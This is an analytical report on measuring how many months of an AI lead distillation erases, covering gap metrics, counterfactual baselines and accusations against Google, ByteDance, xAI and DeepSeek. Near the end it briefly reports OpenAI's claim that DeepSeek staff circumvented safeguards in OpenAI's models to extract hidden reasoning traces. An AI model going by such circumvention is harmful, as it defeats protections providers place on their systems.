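# Evidence that could settle how much of an AI lead distillation erases

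## What distillation is and how a lead is measured in months

Distillation means training one AI model on the answers of another. A developer puts questions to a strong model, the teacher, and trains a second model, the student, to imitate its answers. Developers routinely do this with their own models to make smaller, cheaper versions of them. The practice became a political matter because developers can also use a competitor's model as the teacher. American companies and officials say that Chinese labs do this, and that it takes months off their lag behind the frontier, the most capable models of the day. Others doubt that the effect is large, or that anyone can measure it.

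The Chinese company Moonshot AI announced Kimi K3 on 16 July 2026 as an open-weight model, meaning that anyone may download its parameters. *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?* (scaling01, 2026) reports that a day later it ranked third on the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, a weighted combination of benchmark scores. Only Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, then 37 and 7 days old, ranked higher. Anthropic had already accused Moonshot of drawing more than 3.4 million exchanges (a request and the model's response) from its Claude models.

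It is unclear how much of Kimi K3 came from Claude. scaling01 attributes some of the Chinese gains to distillation but cannot say how much, and lists other possible explanations: following is easier than leading, the index tests skills that are easy to train for, and American labs may be holding back their best models. Responding to Anthropic's accusation, the Interconnects newsletter's *How much does distillation really matter for Chinese LLMs?* doubted that distillation was crucial to the Chinese labs, or that its effect would be easy to measure as a time gap. When another Chinese company, Z.ai, matched leading American models that August, Interconnects' *GLM-5.3* (2026) suggested that the simplest explanation was that Z.ai is very good at its work.

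Two questions run together here. Moonshot may have trained on Claude's answers and still have gained only a few weeks by it.

### What a student can take from a teacher

A language model writes one token at a time (a word or a piece of one), and at each step it computes a probability for every token in its vocabulary. Distillation in the technical sense, which Hinton, Vinyals and Dean introduced in 2015, trains the student to match that whole list of probabilities. Suppose that after "The capital of Australia is" the teacher gives 0.90 to "Canberra", 0.08 to "Sydney" and almost nothing to the rest. The student then minimises

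−Σ p_teacher(w) · log p_student(w), summed over all tokens w,

which is lowest when the two lists agree. It learns the right answer, and also that "Sydney" is a plausible mistake and "Tuesday" is not.

A competitor cannot normally do this because, as Interconnects explains, the interfaces through which customers reach commercial models do not expose the information it requires. The competitor sees only the word "Canberra" and can only minimise −log p_student("Canberra"). This provides much less information per token, but the method still works. Interconnects prefers the term "synthetic data", and Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026) calls the looser use of "distillation" inaccurate. But the looser use has become standard in the argument over Chinese labs, where "distillation" means training a model on the outputs of another developer's model.

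Distillation can transfer much of a model's ability with relatively little text; about 4 billion tokens can be enough. In Epoch AI's example, R1, a reasoning model from the Chinese lab DeepSeek, was distilled into smaller Qwen models from Alibaba. R1 scores 79.8% on AIME, a mathematics competition, while a student with 32 billion parameters scores 72.6% and one with 1.5 billion scores 28.9%. Epoch AI doubts, though, that a student a hundred times smaller than its teacher could keep the teacher's full range of abilities.

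Where a rival's outputs can enter a model's training depends on the stage. In pretraining, the model learns to predict the next token in an enormous body of text, mostly from the web. Next, in supervised fine-tuning, it learns to reproduce example responses. In reinforcement learning, it tries tasks itself and earns a reward for success. "Post-training" means everything after pretraining.

The most direct way to distil a model is to train on its answers. The follower lab (the one whose models reach a given level later) asks the frontier lab's model to fix a bug or plan a task, then fine-tunes its own model on the response. Reasoning traces, the intermediate text that a model writes before its final answer, are more useful because they include the steps as well as the result, so providers tend to hide or summarise them. Google at first showed Gemini's traces but quickly stopped, probably for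 fear of distillation, according to Interconnects.

When no program can check the student's answer, the teacher can also score it against a rubric, and the score becomes the reward in reinforcement learning. Anthropic says DeepSeek used Claude this way. Finally, the teacher can write the tasks, or clean and rewrite data the follower already has. According to Interconnects, most distillation is benign processing of this last kind. This data can also be used in pretraining, alongside AI-generated text that the follower collected from the web without querying a model.

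Reinforcement learning makes a model's successful attempts more likely and its failed ones less likely, so the model has to produce those attempts itself and a teacher cannot supply them. Interconnects notes that generating them accounts for most of the compute. A follower with a perfect set of Claude's answers would still need its own chips and engineering for this stage.

This matters more as post-training grows. Qian's *Why the US May Never Feel Comfortable Pacing* cites an estimate by the analysis firm SemiAnalysis that post-training took about 5% of OpenAI's and Anthropic's combined compute in early 2024 and will take 55% by late 2026, while pretraining falls from 67% to 7%. Z.ai said that GLM-5.3 has the same base model as GLM-5.2 and that every gain came from post-training, according to an announcement quoted in noze's *GLM-5.3* (2026). This shift could help or hinder a follower, because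 a rival's outputs are most useful in post-training, but post-training also includes the work that the follower must do for itself.

### Looking back and looking forward

*How far behind is open-source AI?* (yaroslavvb, 2026) defines the gap as the number of months between the release of a follower's model and the earliest date on which any proprietary model scored at least as high. Z.ai's GLM-5.2, for example, scored 51 on the Artificial Analysis index in June 2026, level with GPT-5.4 from 3.4 months earlier. This measure doesn't account for how far the 2026 frontier was ahead in score when GLM-5.2 came out, by which time Claude Fable 5 stood at 60.

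The backward-looking gap is the time since the frontier lab first reached the follower's current level. The forward-looking gap is the time the follower will need to reach today's frontier, and the two can differ widely. Suppose a frontier lab reaches a score of 50 on 1 March and on 1 July releases a model that scores 62. If the follower reaches 50 on 1 July, the backward gap is four months. If the follower then improves by 1.5 points a month, it needs eight months to gain the missing 12 points, so the forward gap is eight months. Had the frontier lab released nothing in July, the backward gap would still be four months, but the forward gap would be zero.

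Something like this happened with Kimi K3, whose backward gap scaling01 puts at 4.4 to 5.3 months on a broad index of capability. That calculation does not account for the much stronger Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic had announced in April. Moonshot would match Mythos Preview about 8.6 months after its release on Moonshot's own trend, and 11 months after on the trend for Chinese models as a whole. These forward figures are forecasts and depend on the follower keeping its pace. "Gap" without a qualifier normally means the backward gap, and the months that distillation is supposed to have erased are also measured that way.

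Even a backward-looking lead can be measured in several ways, because labs release models every few weeks or months and the follower's score seldom equals that of any earlier model. An analyst can use the next frontier model above that score, use the next one below it, or draw trend lines through both series and measure the gap in months between them. For Kimi K3, the trend lines give 6.1 months, while the neighbouring models give 4.4 to 5.3.

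### What the published gaps measure

The broad index in that calculation is the Epoch Capabilities Index, or ECI, from the research institute Epoch AI. It rests on a model from educational testing. Each benchmark b has a difficulty d and a slope a, each AI model has a single capability C, and the expected score is

1 / (1 + e^(−a(C − d))).

A model whose capability equals a benchmark's difficulty should score 50% on it. Epoch estimates all the capabilities and difficulties together from the available scores, so a model doesn't need a score on every benchmark.

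Edwards and Emberson (2026), in *Open models lag state-of-the-art closed models by 4 months*, used the ECI to compare open-weight models with closed ones from 1 January to 28 May 2026. For each day, they took the best open model and found the latest date on which the best closed model was not significantly better. The average lag was four months, compared with three months for the period from January 2023 to October 2025. This test is generous to open models because the open model needs to win in only 5% of paired resamplings of the data. Requiring the open model to have the higher central estimate raises the average lag to six months.

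In the same analysis, the gap averages eight ECI points. Epoch AI finds that the ECI frontier has risen by 14 points a year since September 2024, and at that rate eight points take roughly seven months. The stricter reading looks closer to what most people mean by having caught up.

Edwards and Emberson compare open models with closed ones, not Chinese models with American ones, though the two groupings overlap heavily. They also count from public release, and labs can hold finished models back. Anthropic's staff, for example, had access to Mythos Preview from 24 February, six weeks before its announcement.

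In July 2026, the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) published *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, which found that these models lagged by 4 to 7 months in cyber skills, down from 6 to 10 months through most of 2025. The 4-month figure comes from 70 narrow tasks such as reverse engineering, and the 7-month figure comes from simulated networks that a model must attack over many steps. AISI warns against inferring anything about other capabilities from these results. Its American counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), also tested GLM-5.2 and reported separate results for overall and cyber capability (CAISI, 2026). CAISI had earlier placed DeepSeek V4 Pro about eight months behind the frontier, based on nine benchmarks in five areas, according to Digital Today.

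These are all observed gaps, not estimates of what the gap would have been without distillation. Side by side they show how much hangs on the yardstick:

| Model | Yardstick | Level with | Backward gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V4 Pro (April 2026) | Nine benchmarks, CAISI | GPT-5 | about 8 months |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | Narrow cyber tasks, AISI | Claude Opus 4.5 | 5 months |
| GLM-5.2 (June 2026) | Overall capability, CAISI | GPT-5.2 | about 6 months |
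| GLM-5.2 | Cyber capability, CAISI | Claude Opus 4.6 | about 4 months |
| GLM-5.2 | Simulated networks, AISI | Claude Opus 4.5 | just under 7 months |
| GLM-5.2 | Artificial Analysis index, yaroslavvb | GPT-5.4 | 3.4 months |
| Kimi K3 (July 2026) | ECI, scaling01 | between GPT-5.3-Codex and GPT-5.4 Pro | 4.4 to 5.3 months |
| Kimi K3 | Artificial Analysis index, scaling01 | between neighbouring models | 1.2 to 1.6 months |

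Part of the spread comes from what goes into each index. Agent tasks and short coding problems, where Kimi K3 is strong, make up 58% of the Artificial Analysis index by scaling01's count. On FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, Kimi K3 scored below GPT-5.2 Pro, a model seven months older.

Followers also seem to train towards public benchmarks. Epoch AI gives this as a plausible reason why open models do worse on private ones, and the LessWrong post *How far behind are open models* finds that public benchmarks understate the gap by almost a factor of two. The post also notes that private benchmarks may overstate the gap, because testers often run Chinese models through outside hosting companies, and poor hosting may make the models look weaker than they are.

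Distillation could produce an uneven profile. According to Interconnects, it should bring very large gains in skills for which a lab lacks its own training pipeline, and much smaller gains elsewhere. The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* raises distillation as a possible explanation for Kimi K3's weakness at writing software exploits. That weakness is thin evidence of distillation, because a lab that focused its own reinforcement learning on coding agents and neglected exploits would show much the same profile. CAISI also notes that its cyber estimate for Kimi K3 rests on a single benchmark of 41 tasks.

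The figures from autumn 2026 also need care because they cover specific skills. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* gives a September lag of about 7 months on reasoning about furniture assembly from photographs, and an October lag of 6 to 7 months on cyber skills for GLM-5.3. Its latest figure for general capability is four months, from May. In November, Tom's Hardware's *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* presented the cyber result as a gap in general intelligence, alongside a forecast that the lag could widen to nine months.

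Other autumn figures are not in months. The Business Times' *US lead in AI over China narrows after DeepSeek gains* (2026) reported that Chinese models trailed by a record low of 3%, based on scores of 81.1 and 83.4 on the LiveBench benchmark. Converting that gap into time would require knowing when an American model first passed 81.1. 박 (2026) reported on 26 October, in *중국 AI, 미국 턱밑 추격…문샷AI·딥시크 'AA 평가' 최상위권*, that Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro was three points behind the best American model on the Artificial Analysis index. A month later, Tom's Hardware reported that the same Kimi model was 18 points behind, at 47 against 65. Artificial Analysis had changed its method in the meantime, and American labs had moved ahead, so the difference between the two gaps does not measure lost time.

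A different cyber test can reverse the order. In November the Israeli firm A Security had seven models look for flaws it had planted in web applications built for the test. Infosecurity Magazine's *Chinese AI Models Top Vulnerability Discovery New Test* reports that DeepSeek V4.1 Flash found 93% of the flaws per run and GLM-5.3 found 86%, which matched or beat all five closed models from Google, xAI and OpenAI. The firm tested no Anthropic model, so the result does not show that the Chinese models match the frontier.

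## What "erased" is measured against

To say that distillation erased part of a follower's lag, one needs the observed gap and also the gap as it would have been if the follower had not distilled:

months erased = gap in the counterfactual − gap observed.

Both gaps are measured back from the same date, using the same yardstick. Suppose that on 1 December a follower's best model matches the frontier of 1 July, an observed gap of five months. If it would have matched only the frontier of 1 May without distillation, the counterfactual gap is seven months and distillation erased two. These are two months of the frontier's progress, so a follower that improves faster than the frontier could make them up in less than two months of its own work.

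The formula simplifies by treating the frontier's history as the same in both worlds. Epoch AI points out that rich labs also copy from poorer ones, especially when the poorer ones publish their models, so Anthropic might progress slightly more slowly if Moonshot were weaker.

The counterfactual gap has no defined value until someone describes the counterfactual. Greenland (2005) explains in *Epidemiologic measures and policy formulation* that an effect is a contrast between the outcomes of two actions in the same subject, so "the effect of smoking a pack a day" is meaningless without a baseline. Smoking a pack a day can cause lung cancer compared with not smoking, but it can prevent lung cancer compared with smoking two packs. "Distillation erased four months" is likewise neither true nor false until the speaker names the alternative.

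The American accusations imply at least two baselines. A White House memorandum of 23 April 2026, which Lebovic (2026) quotes in *Chinese models are sometimes better, even if they're distilled*, objects to "surreptitious, unauthorized distillation campaigns". The natural comparison there is with a world in which followers use only authorised access. Anthropic's accusation, as Interconnects quotes it, compares distillation with the time and cost of developing the same capabilities "independently", which suggests a world with no outside teacher at all. (The quoted part of the memorandum mentions lower cost but makes no claim about time.)

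It also matters how the distillation stops. Greenland gives the example of a heavy smoker who dies of lung cancer at 54. If he had never smoked, he might have lived for decades. If a new drug had cured the tumour, he might soon have died of heart disease, because smoking had damaged his arteries too. In both cases he does not die of lung cancer, but how long he lives depends on what prevented it. Likewise, a lab that stops distilling because Anthropic closes its accounts also loses Claude's help with everyday programming, whereas a lab that stops because its own management forbids the practice can keep that help.

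In any of these worlds, the follower can still copy ideas. Epoch AI distinguishes this from training on a rival's outputs and gives two examples. After OpenAI released o1, the first reasoning model, several labs produced their own within months, sometimes with several times less training compute. A small academic team came close to reproducing AlphaFold 2, Google DeepMind's program for predicting protein structures, within seven months of its release. A lab that had never seen one of Claude's answers would still know what Claude can do, and could work out what is worth trying from that alone.

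### Four worlds without distillation

The mildest counterfactual is authorised access only, where nobody opens fraudulent accounts but a follower may buy whatever the frontier lab sells. Frontier labs do not currently sell training rights. According to Interconnects, their terms of service have long forbidden customers to use outputs for competing models, though the labs took no action against smaller developers. Sequoia Capital's *To Distill, or Not to Distill?* proposes that frontier labs start selling training rights to verified Western and allied companies, with metering, audits and possibly a delay behind the frontier.

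The venture capital firm's proposal would exclude Moonshot. But if Moonshot could buy a licence of this kind, it would train on much the same answers as before, pay more for them, and have to wait out any delay in the licence. Measured against that scenario, the number of months erased could be close to zero. If nobody will sell a licence, the follower has to find another teacher model.

That leads to a world with only open-weight teachers, in which no lab trains on the outputs of closed American models such as Claude and GPT, but anyone may train on models whose weights are public. How much a follower loses by switching depends on how much better the closed teachers are. Lambert (2026), in *How distillation is used today and what performance uplift it gives*, doubts that they are reliably better. (Lambert also writes Interconnects, so the two sources are not independent.) OpenThoughts and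 Olmo, two projects that publish their training data, have had great difficulty updating their recipes to use the strongest models as teachers. The best teacher is often a smaller model that nobody expected. Researchers can also see the reasoning traces of open-weight models and modify the models themselves.

Switching to open-weight teachers would hurt a lab most in a field that is new to it. Lambert's example is CritPt, a physics benchmark on which American labs are far ahead. As a first step, a follower could collect some problems and fine-tune on a frontier model's answers. With only open-weight teachers, it would have to pay physicists to write those answers or wait until an open model became good at physics.

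Under a stricter counterfactual, the follower may use only human work and the outputs of its own models. It could hire mathematicians, programmers and doctors to write worked solutions, as American labs do through data companies such as Scale and Surge. This is slower and more expensive than querying a model, and people disagree about whether Chinese suppliers could match the quality.

The follower could instead spend more on its own reinforcement learning and take its starting examples from its model's successful attempts. DeepSeek showed with R1-Zero in early 2025 that a pretrained model can learn to reason through reinforcement learning alone. The method was less efficient than starting from worked examples, and the model's reasoning was harder to read.

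The technical report *MAI-Thinking-1* (Microsoft AI, 2026) describes a large model that the company says it built this way. Microsoft pretrained the model on 30 trillion tokens without using synthetic text from language models, and tried to filter AI-generated text out of the data it collected. Reinforcement learning then began without any reasoning traces for the model to imitate. In Microsoft's own tests, the model scores 97.0% on the 2025 AIME and is competitive with Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.6 on a wide range of benchmarks.

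A well-funded lab can evidently get quite far without an outside teacher model. But Microsoft pretrained the model on about 8,000 of Nvidia's GB200 chips, and a Chinese lab with fewer chips might get less far. A single model also can't show how much longer development took without a teacher, since that would require comparing it with an otherwise identical model trained with one. Microsoft AI concedes that imitation is the faster way to acquire a capability.

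Suppose the follower in the earlier example, which is five months behind, would be six months behind with only open-weight teachers, because it would lose some quality in a few fields. With no outside teachers it would be nine months behind, because it would first have to recruit experts and then run reinforcement learning for longer. Distillation has then erased one month (6 − 5) measured against the first alternative, or four (9 − 5) measured against the second. Two analysts could give these different answers while agreeing on every fact about how the lab trained its model.

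They would also be answering different policy questions. If the American companies blocked every attempt to train on Claude and GPT, they would regain one month of their lead. They would regain the other three only if the follower also lost its open-weight teacher models, which the owners of closed models cannot bring about because many of those weights are already on other people's computers.

### When one lab stops

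The counterfactual can also be a single lab that stops distilling while its rivals continue. ByteDance, the Chinese owner of TikTok, is in roughly this position. Its founder has told staff not to distil rival systems, even if that means giving up short-term gains, according to The Standard's *ByteDance founder tells staff to avoid AI distillation, The Paper reports*. Such a lab can hire experts or invest more in reinforcement learning, and accept a lower rank while it waits for results. It can also learn from its rivals' papers and, if its own rule allows, from their open-weight models.

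The amount of the lead that distillation erases can differ a great deal between a lab and its country, because the national gap is the gap of whichever lab is ahead. Suppose a country's two leading labs, A and B, are 5 and 5.5 months behind the frontier. If A alone stops distilling and falls to 8 months behind, distillation had erased three months for A, but the national gap grows only from 5 to 5.5 because B now leads. If B alone stops, the national gap does not change. If both stop and B falls to 8.5, the national gap grows to 8, an increase of three months, although the two separate effects add up to only half a month.

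This makes it risky to generalise from one lab's experience. It is also risky to compare a lab that abstains from distillation with one that distils. ByteDance and Moonshot differ in staff, chips and data as well as in their policy on distillation. In Greenland's terms, the difference between their gaps is a measure of association because it compares two subjects, whereas the formula compares the same lab under two policies.

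### Learning from a model that has already learned

The six-month figure in the example depends on an assumption about the open-weight teachers. Suppose Lab A trains on Claude's answers and publishes its weights, and Lab B then distills from A's model without ever sending Claude a request. Whether B gained anything from Claude depends on how good A's model would have been without Claude's answers.

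If the counterfactual changes only B's behaviour, A's model stays as good as it is. If it removes Claude's outputs from everybody's training, A's model gets worse and B has a weaker teacher. B might then be seven months behind instead of six, and closed American models would account for two months of its progress instead of one. The narrower counterfactual suits a complaint about B's conduct. Measuring the total contribution of closed models to Chinese progress requires the broader one, which is much harder to estimate because it requires a guess about every model in the chain.

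Such chains can be long. Sequoia Capital cites a count in which 1% of new fine-tunes and adaptations of open models were based on Alibaba's Qwen models in January 2024, and 69% were in February 2026. A model adapted from Qwen inherits whatever Alibaba trained into Qwen's weights, including anything that came from a rival, even though adapting weights is not distillation.

Some distillation chains lead back to the United States. Thinking Machines Lab, an American company, released an open-weight model called Inkling in July 2026. It pretrained Inkling itself on 45 trillion tokens, then began post-training with supervised fine-tuning on synthetic data from open-weight models, including Moonshot's Kimi K2.5. Anthropic's accusation against Moonshot raises the possibility that Kimi K2.5 learned from Claude but does not establish it. If it did, Inkling also learned from Claude indirectly.

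The definition also applies to this case, because it doesn't depend on nationality or on whether the training was lawful. Inkling is a student of Kimi K2.5, and the months erased depend on what its developer would have used instead, as they do for a Chinese lab. If Thinking Machines could have used another open-weight teacher, Kimi's contribution may be negligible. Without any outside teachers, the company would have had to start reinforcement learning from scratch, as Microsoft did.

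Thinking Machines adds that this first step took a small fraction of the compute, and that most went into reinforcement learning with more than 30 million attempts at tasks. Kimi may still have saved the company more time than that fraction suggests. A model that never solves a task earns no reward and has nothing to learn from, so the initial examples can determine how soon reinforcement learning begins to work, even if training on them takes little compute. How much sooner it began to work for Inkling is unknown.

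### Code, grades and spare chips

A rival's model can also help a lab without supplying training data. For example, engineers at a follower lab might ask Claude to write the software that schedules their training runs. This may save weeks, but it isn't distillation, because the lab doesn't train its model on Claude's output. If the lab saves those coding sessions and later fine-tunes on them, that is distillation.

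Grading is a more borderline case of distillation. The student never copies Claude's sentences, but its parameters change in response to Claude's scores, so it is still training on another model's outputs. scaling01 also accepts that using a stronger model as a judge can count. Grading probably saves little time. Lambert argues that grading by a model during reinforcement learning is too messy to bring a big improvement, and that Chinese labs could not afford the strongest models for it. He thinks DeepSeek more likely used Claude this way as a small experiment, or to get an internal model started.

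Blocking the follower's account stops the fine-tuning, the grading and the programming help together, so the resulting setback reflects the loss of all access, not just distillation. If the follower falls back by two months, distillation might account for one and ordinary software engineering for the other. An analyst who calls the whole two months "erased by distillation" would then be overstating distillation's effect.

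Distillation can also help indirectly, by freeing chips. Interconnects calls it "a shortcut to more compute". Generating synthetic data takes a lot of computing. The developers of Olmo 3 used millions of GPU hours for it, on a government supercomputer and on donated cloud credits. A Chinese lab with more money than chips can buy finished answers from an American provider, whose machines do the computing. This matters a lot to Chinese labs because they are so short of compute. Epoch AI estimates that Anthropic spent more than ten times as much on compute in 2025 as MiniMax and Z.ai combined.

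Suppose a lab has its cluster for 100 days and would need 20 of them to generate training data. If it gets the data from Claude, it can spend those 20 days on reinforcement learning. Its model may then improve at tasks that don't appear in Claude's answers, and nobody could tell from the model's behaviour that Claude was the cause.

These gains belong in the months erased, because the lab would not have had them otherwise. To capture them, the counterfactual has to give the lab the same money and chips and let it decide afresh how to use them. An experiment that trains two models with identical compute, one with Claude's answers and one without, misses these gains. An open-weight teacher would not free the chips in the same way, because the lab would have to run the teacher itself or rent machines to do so.

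### When dependence costs time

The number of months erased can change over time and even become negative, so any figure for it needs a date. Suppose a lab that distils is five months behind after one year and would have been nine months behind without outside teachers. Distillation has then erased four months. Two years later the lab is still five months behind, but if it had been forced to build its own data teams and reinforcement learning at the start, it might be only three months behind. In that case, distillation has added two months to its lag, and the number of months erased is 3 − 5 = −2.

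ByteDance's founder argues that distillation interferes with real long-term breakthroughs, according to The Standard. Microsoft AI argues on technical grounds that capabilities acquired by imitation lack the "steerability and robustness" that long runs of reinforcement learning require. Microsoft AI presents this as a design principle, and both companies have an interest in portraying abstaining from distillation as a strength.

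Better evidence comes from an older form of copying. In *Industrial Espionage and Productivity*, Glitz and Meyersson (2020) studied what East Germany gained from its informants in the West between 1970 and 1989. They assigned the items in the foreign intelligence service's surviving database (189,725 in the working paper of the same title, Glitz and Meyersson 2017) to industries, and found that industries that received more information went on to close more of their productivity gap with West Germany. They estimate in the published version that without espionage, East German productivity relative to West German would have been 13.3% lower at the end of the Cold War.

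Glitz and Meyersson's estimate has the same structure as months erased, because it compares the gap that would have existed without copying with the gap that actually occurred. They also found that espionage tended to crowd out East Germany's own research and development. Without the stolen information, East Germany would probably have done more research of its own, so a calculation that removed the information but left domestic research at its actual level would exaggerate the loss. Even so, they judge that the programme was a success on balance over two decades.

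Chinese AI labs are probably not neglecting their own work to the same degree. Interconnects infers from their published research that their infrastructure for reinforcement learning is excellent. Student models can also overtake their teachers. In Thinking Machines' own results, Inkling beats Kimi K2.5 by 97.1% to 95.8% on AIME 2026 and by 54.3% to 50.7% on the public part of SWE-Bench Pro, a software engineering test, though it loses on some other tests. Epoch AI adds that a lab that has caught up cheaply is better placed to leap ahead later. On that view, an early gain of a few months grows over time, and a lab that refuses to distil may never make up the difference.

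## Accusations from 2023 to 2025 and the evidence offered

Showing that distillation shortened a follower's lag requires evidence that the follower obtained a rival's answers (access), that it trained a model on them (training use), and that this made the model better or brought it out earlier than otherwise (capability gained). Either of the first two can be true without the next. A lab may use ChatGPT only for everyday programming, or it may fine-tune on a million of ChatGPT's answers and get a model no better than an open-weight teacher would have given it.

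The accusations that journalists, companies and officials made between 2023 and 2025 were about access and training use. In most cases, the accuser kept the underlying evidence private.

### Bard, ByteDance and Grok

In March 2023, while Google was previewing Bard, its answer to ChatGPT, the technology news site The Information reported that Google researcher Jacob Devlin had resigned after raising a concern about Bard's training data with chief executive Sundar Pichai and other senior managers. According to a passage quoted by 9to5Google, Devlin believed the Bard team was relying heavily on ShareGPT, a website where people post their ChatGPT conversations. Some of his colleagues thought this broke OpenAI's terms of service.

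The public saw only a report of what Devlin believed, with no training data or internal documents. Google replied that "Bard is not trained on any data from ShareGPT or ChatGPT". When The Verge asked whether Google had ever used ChatGPT data for Bard, the company's spokesman only pointed back to that statement, BGR noted. The denial is in the present tense, and according to Thurrott, one of The Information's sources had said that Google had by then stopped using such data, so the accusation and the denial could both be true. Devlin was in a good position to know, but he left for OpenAI, so he may have had an interest in the matter.

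If Devlin was right, Google distilled ChatGPT without needing access to it, because ShareGPT's users had already published the conversations. OpenAI would therefore have seen nothing unusual in its records. Only Google could have settled whether he was right, and it does not appear to have done so.

The accusation against ByteDance later that year was better supported. On 16 December 2023, The Verge reported, citing internal sources, that the company had secretly used OpenAI's technology to build a language model codenamed Project Seed. ByteDance allegedly used it for nearly the whole project, including training and evaluation. AI Business' *TikTok Parent Allegedly Used OpenAI's API to Build Rival Models* describes messages in which employees discussed how to "whitewash" the evidence by masking data.

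ByteDance disputed the scale of this but admitted part of it. It acknowledged that it had used GPT-generated data to annotate its model and said it had removed the data around the middle of 2023, according to TechNode's *OpenAI suspends ByteDance's access to ChatGPT after it reportedly violates usage terms* (2023). It also said that in April 2023 it had introduced safeguards against breaking OpenAI's terms, according to Caixin Global's *ByteDance rebuts claims it violated OpenAI terms of use* (2023). OpenAI called ByteDance's use "minimal" but suspended its account pending an investigation. OpenAI does not appear to have published the result.

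So ByteDance had access and, at least early on, trained on the outputs. "Almost the whole of the project" and "minimal" could both be true, since a lab can make light use of a rival's model at many stages. OpenAI also may not have seen all of ByteDance's use, because most of it ran through Microsoft's Azure cloud service.

When ByteDance removed the GPT-generated annotations from its training data in mid-2023, it could have roughly measured how much they helped by training the same model with and without them. If it did, it has not published the result.

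The accusation against xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, began with a screenshot that the security tester Jax Winterbourne posted publicly on 8 December 2023, a day or so after the company's chatbot Grok went into wide release. In it, Grok refused a request because it went against "OpenAI's use case policy". CCStartup's *Elon Musk's new AI bot, Grok, causes stir* (2023) pointed out that xAI did not deny that Grok behaved this way.

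Igor Babuschkin, an engineer at xAI, offered an explanation in a post that the Daily Dot reproduced. He wrote that the web was full of ChatGPT outputs and that xAI had accidentally picked some up when it trained Grok on web data. He called the problem very rare and added that xAI had used no OpenAI code. That last point answered users who, according to The Hindu, wondered whether xAI had trained Grok on OpenAI's codebase, but it is irrelevant to distillation, which needs none of the teacher's code. Accidental training on ChatGPT outputs is a real alternative explanation, because web text can make a model give the wrong name for itself. The screenshot therefore suggests that some of ChatGPT's text reached Grok, but it doesn't show how.

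On 30 April 2026, in Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI, the company's lawyer asked him under cross-examination whether xAI had distilled OpenAI's models. Musk said that AI companies generally do this. When the lawyer asked if that meant yes, he answered "Partly", according to WIRED's *Elon Musk Seemingly Admits xAI Has Used OpenAI's Models*.

This is good evidence of training use, because Musk was testifying against his own company's interest. But no version of Grok or date was mentioned in the exchange, so Babuschkin's explanation of the 2023 incident may still be correct. Musk also told the court that it is standard practice to use other AIs to "validate your AI", according to TechRound, citing Reuters. Validating could mean distillation, if a rival's model grades training examples, or it could just mean that engineers compare finished models.

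Musk did not estimate how much xAI had gained from distillation. In the same testimony, he ranked Anthropic, OpenAI and Google ahead of the rest of the field, according to Techlusive's *Elon Musk reveals xAI relied on OpenAI models "partly" to train Grok* (2026). That ranking reflects where he thought xAI stood after whatever distillation it had done, so we can't tell from it whether xAI would have been further behind without distillation.

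### January 2025: "indications" and "substantial evidence"

On 20 January 2025, DeepSeek released R1, a reasoning model comparable to OpenAI's o1, which it claimed to have built with little money and hardware. American technology shares fell sharply the following week, and people began to ask how a small Chinese company had built it.

David Sacks, President Trump's adviser on AI, told Fox News on 28 January that there was "substantial evidence" that DeepSeek had distilled OpenAI's models, but did not describe it. OpenAI said the next day only that it had seen "indications" of distillation. DeepSeek did not reply to emails asking for comment, according to a Wall Street Journal story that Mint republished.

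Bloomberg gave the most concrete detail, reporting that Microsoft's security researchers had seen people they believed might be linked to DeepSeek withdraw large amounts of data through OpenAI's interface in the autumn of 2024. OODA Loop's *OpenAI claims DeepSeek distilled US models to gain an edge* recounts that OpenAI and Microsoft then investigated whether DeepSeek had obtained data without authorisation.

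The timing fits, because autumn 2024 was just before DeepSeek released V3 and R1, which is built on V3. But Microsoft's observation concerns only access. Even the link to DeepSeek was a belief, and nobody published the number or content of the requests. The content matters because ten million tokens of solved mathematics problems would be far more useful for building R1 than ten million tokens of translated product descriptions, though both would look like a large withdrawal of data.

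Some press coverage went further than the accusers. CNBC's *How DeepSeek used distillation to train its artificial intelligence model* presented the alleged distillation as fact without offering evidence. Some of the confusion may have arisen because DeepSeek had openly said that it used distillation with open models from Meta and Alibaba, and to build one of its own models from another. But in the best-known case, R1 was the teacher and the small Qwen models were the students, so that case is not evidence that DeepSeek trained R1 on ChatGPT.

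Journalists also cited experiments that seemed to show how much time distillation saves. The Journal reported that NovaSky, a research group at Berkeley, had built a model for $450 that it considered on par with a recent OpenAI model. CNBC gave the training time as 19 hours. But NovaSky's teacher was an open model from Alibaba, so the experiment did not test how much a developer gains by training on OpenAI's answers. The $450 also covered only the last step, because somebody else had already paid to pretrain the model that NovaSky started from. By contrast, DeepSeek had to pretrain V3 itself, even if it distilled OpenAI's models.

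Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, doubted that DeepSeek's low costs were unusual. He wrote that DeepSeek's flagship model was "an expected point on an ongoing cost reduction curve". Amodei had an interest in reassuring his investors, but if he was right, the low costs are weak evidence of distillation, because a competent lab would have reached similar costs at about that time without it.

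### The House committee's report

On 16 April 2025, the House Select Committee on the CCP, which examines US competition with the Chinese Communist Party, published the report *DeepSeek Unmasked*. After meeting American industry leaders, the committee found it "highly likely" that DeepSeek had used distillation to copy leading American models. It wrote that DeepSeek's staff had used aliases, bought dozens of accounts and hidden the payments behind a network of international banking channels. The industry leaders had told the committee they had "high confidence" in this.

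The committee printed no account or payment records. Its most specific evidence is a passage from a letter in which OpenAI described the results of its own review.

OpenAI wrote that DeepSeek employees had circumvented safeguards in OpenAI's models to extract reasoning outputs. This is a more serious claim about access than Microsoft's because it concerns the reasoning traces that providers try to hide. OpenAI then wrote that such outputs "can be used" for distillation, but did not say that it had seen DeepSeek train on them. OpenAI would have been unlikely to see this, since any training would have happened on DeepSeek's computers.

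A second finding is more closely related to training. According to OpenAI, DeepSeek employees used OpenAI's models to grade responses and to filter and transform training data. OpenAI could plausibly recognise this kind of work in its own records, such as a request to choose the better of two answers to a mathematics problem. But it could not see whether DeepSeek used the grades to train R1 or an experimental model it later abandoned. Even if DeepSeek did use them to train R1, the model may have gained little if Lambert is right that a rival's grades bring little improvement.

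OpenAI also wrote that R1's reasoning structures and phrases resembled those of its own models. It published no examples and no test that others could repeat, and such similarities can have causes other than distillation.

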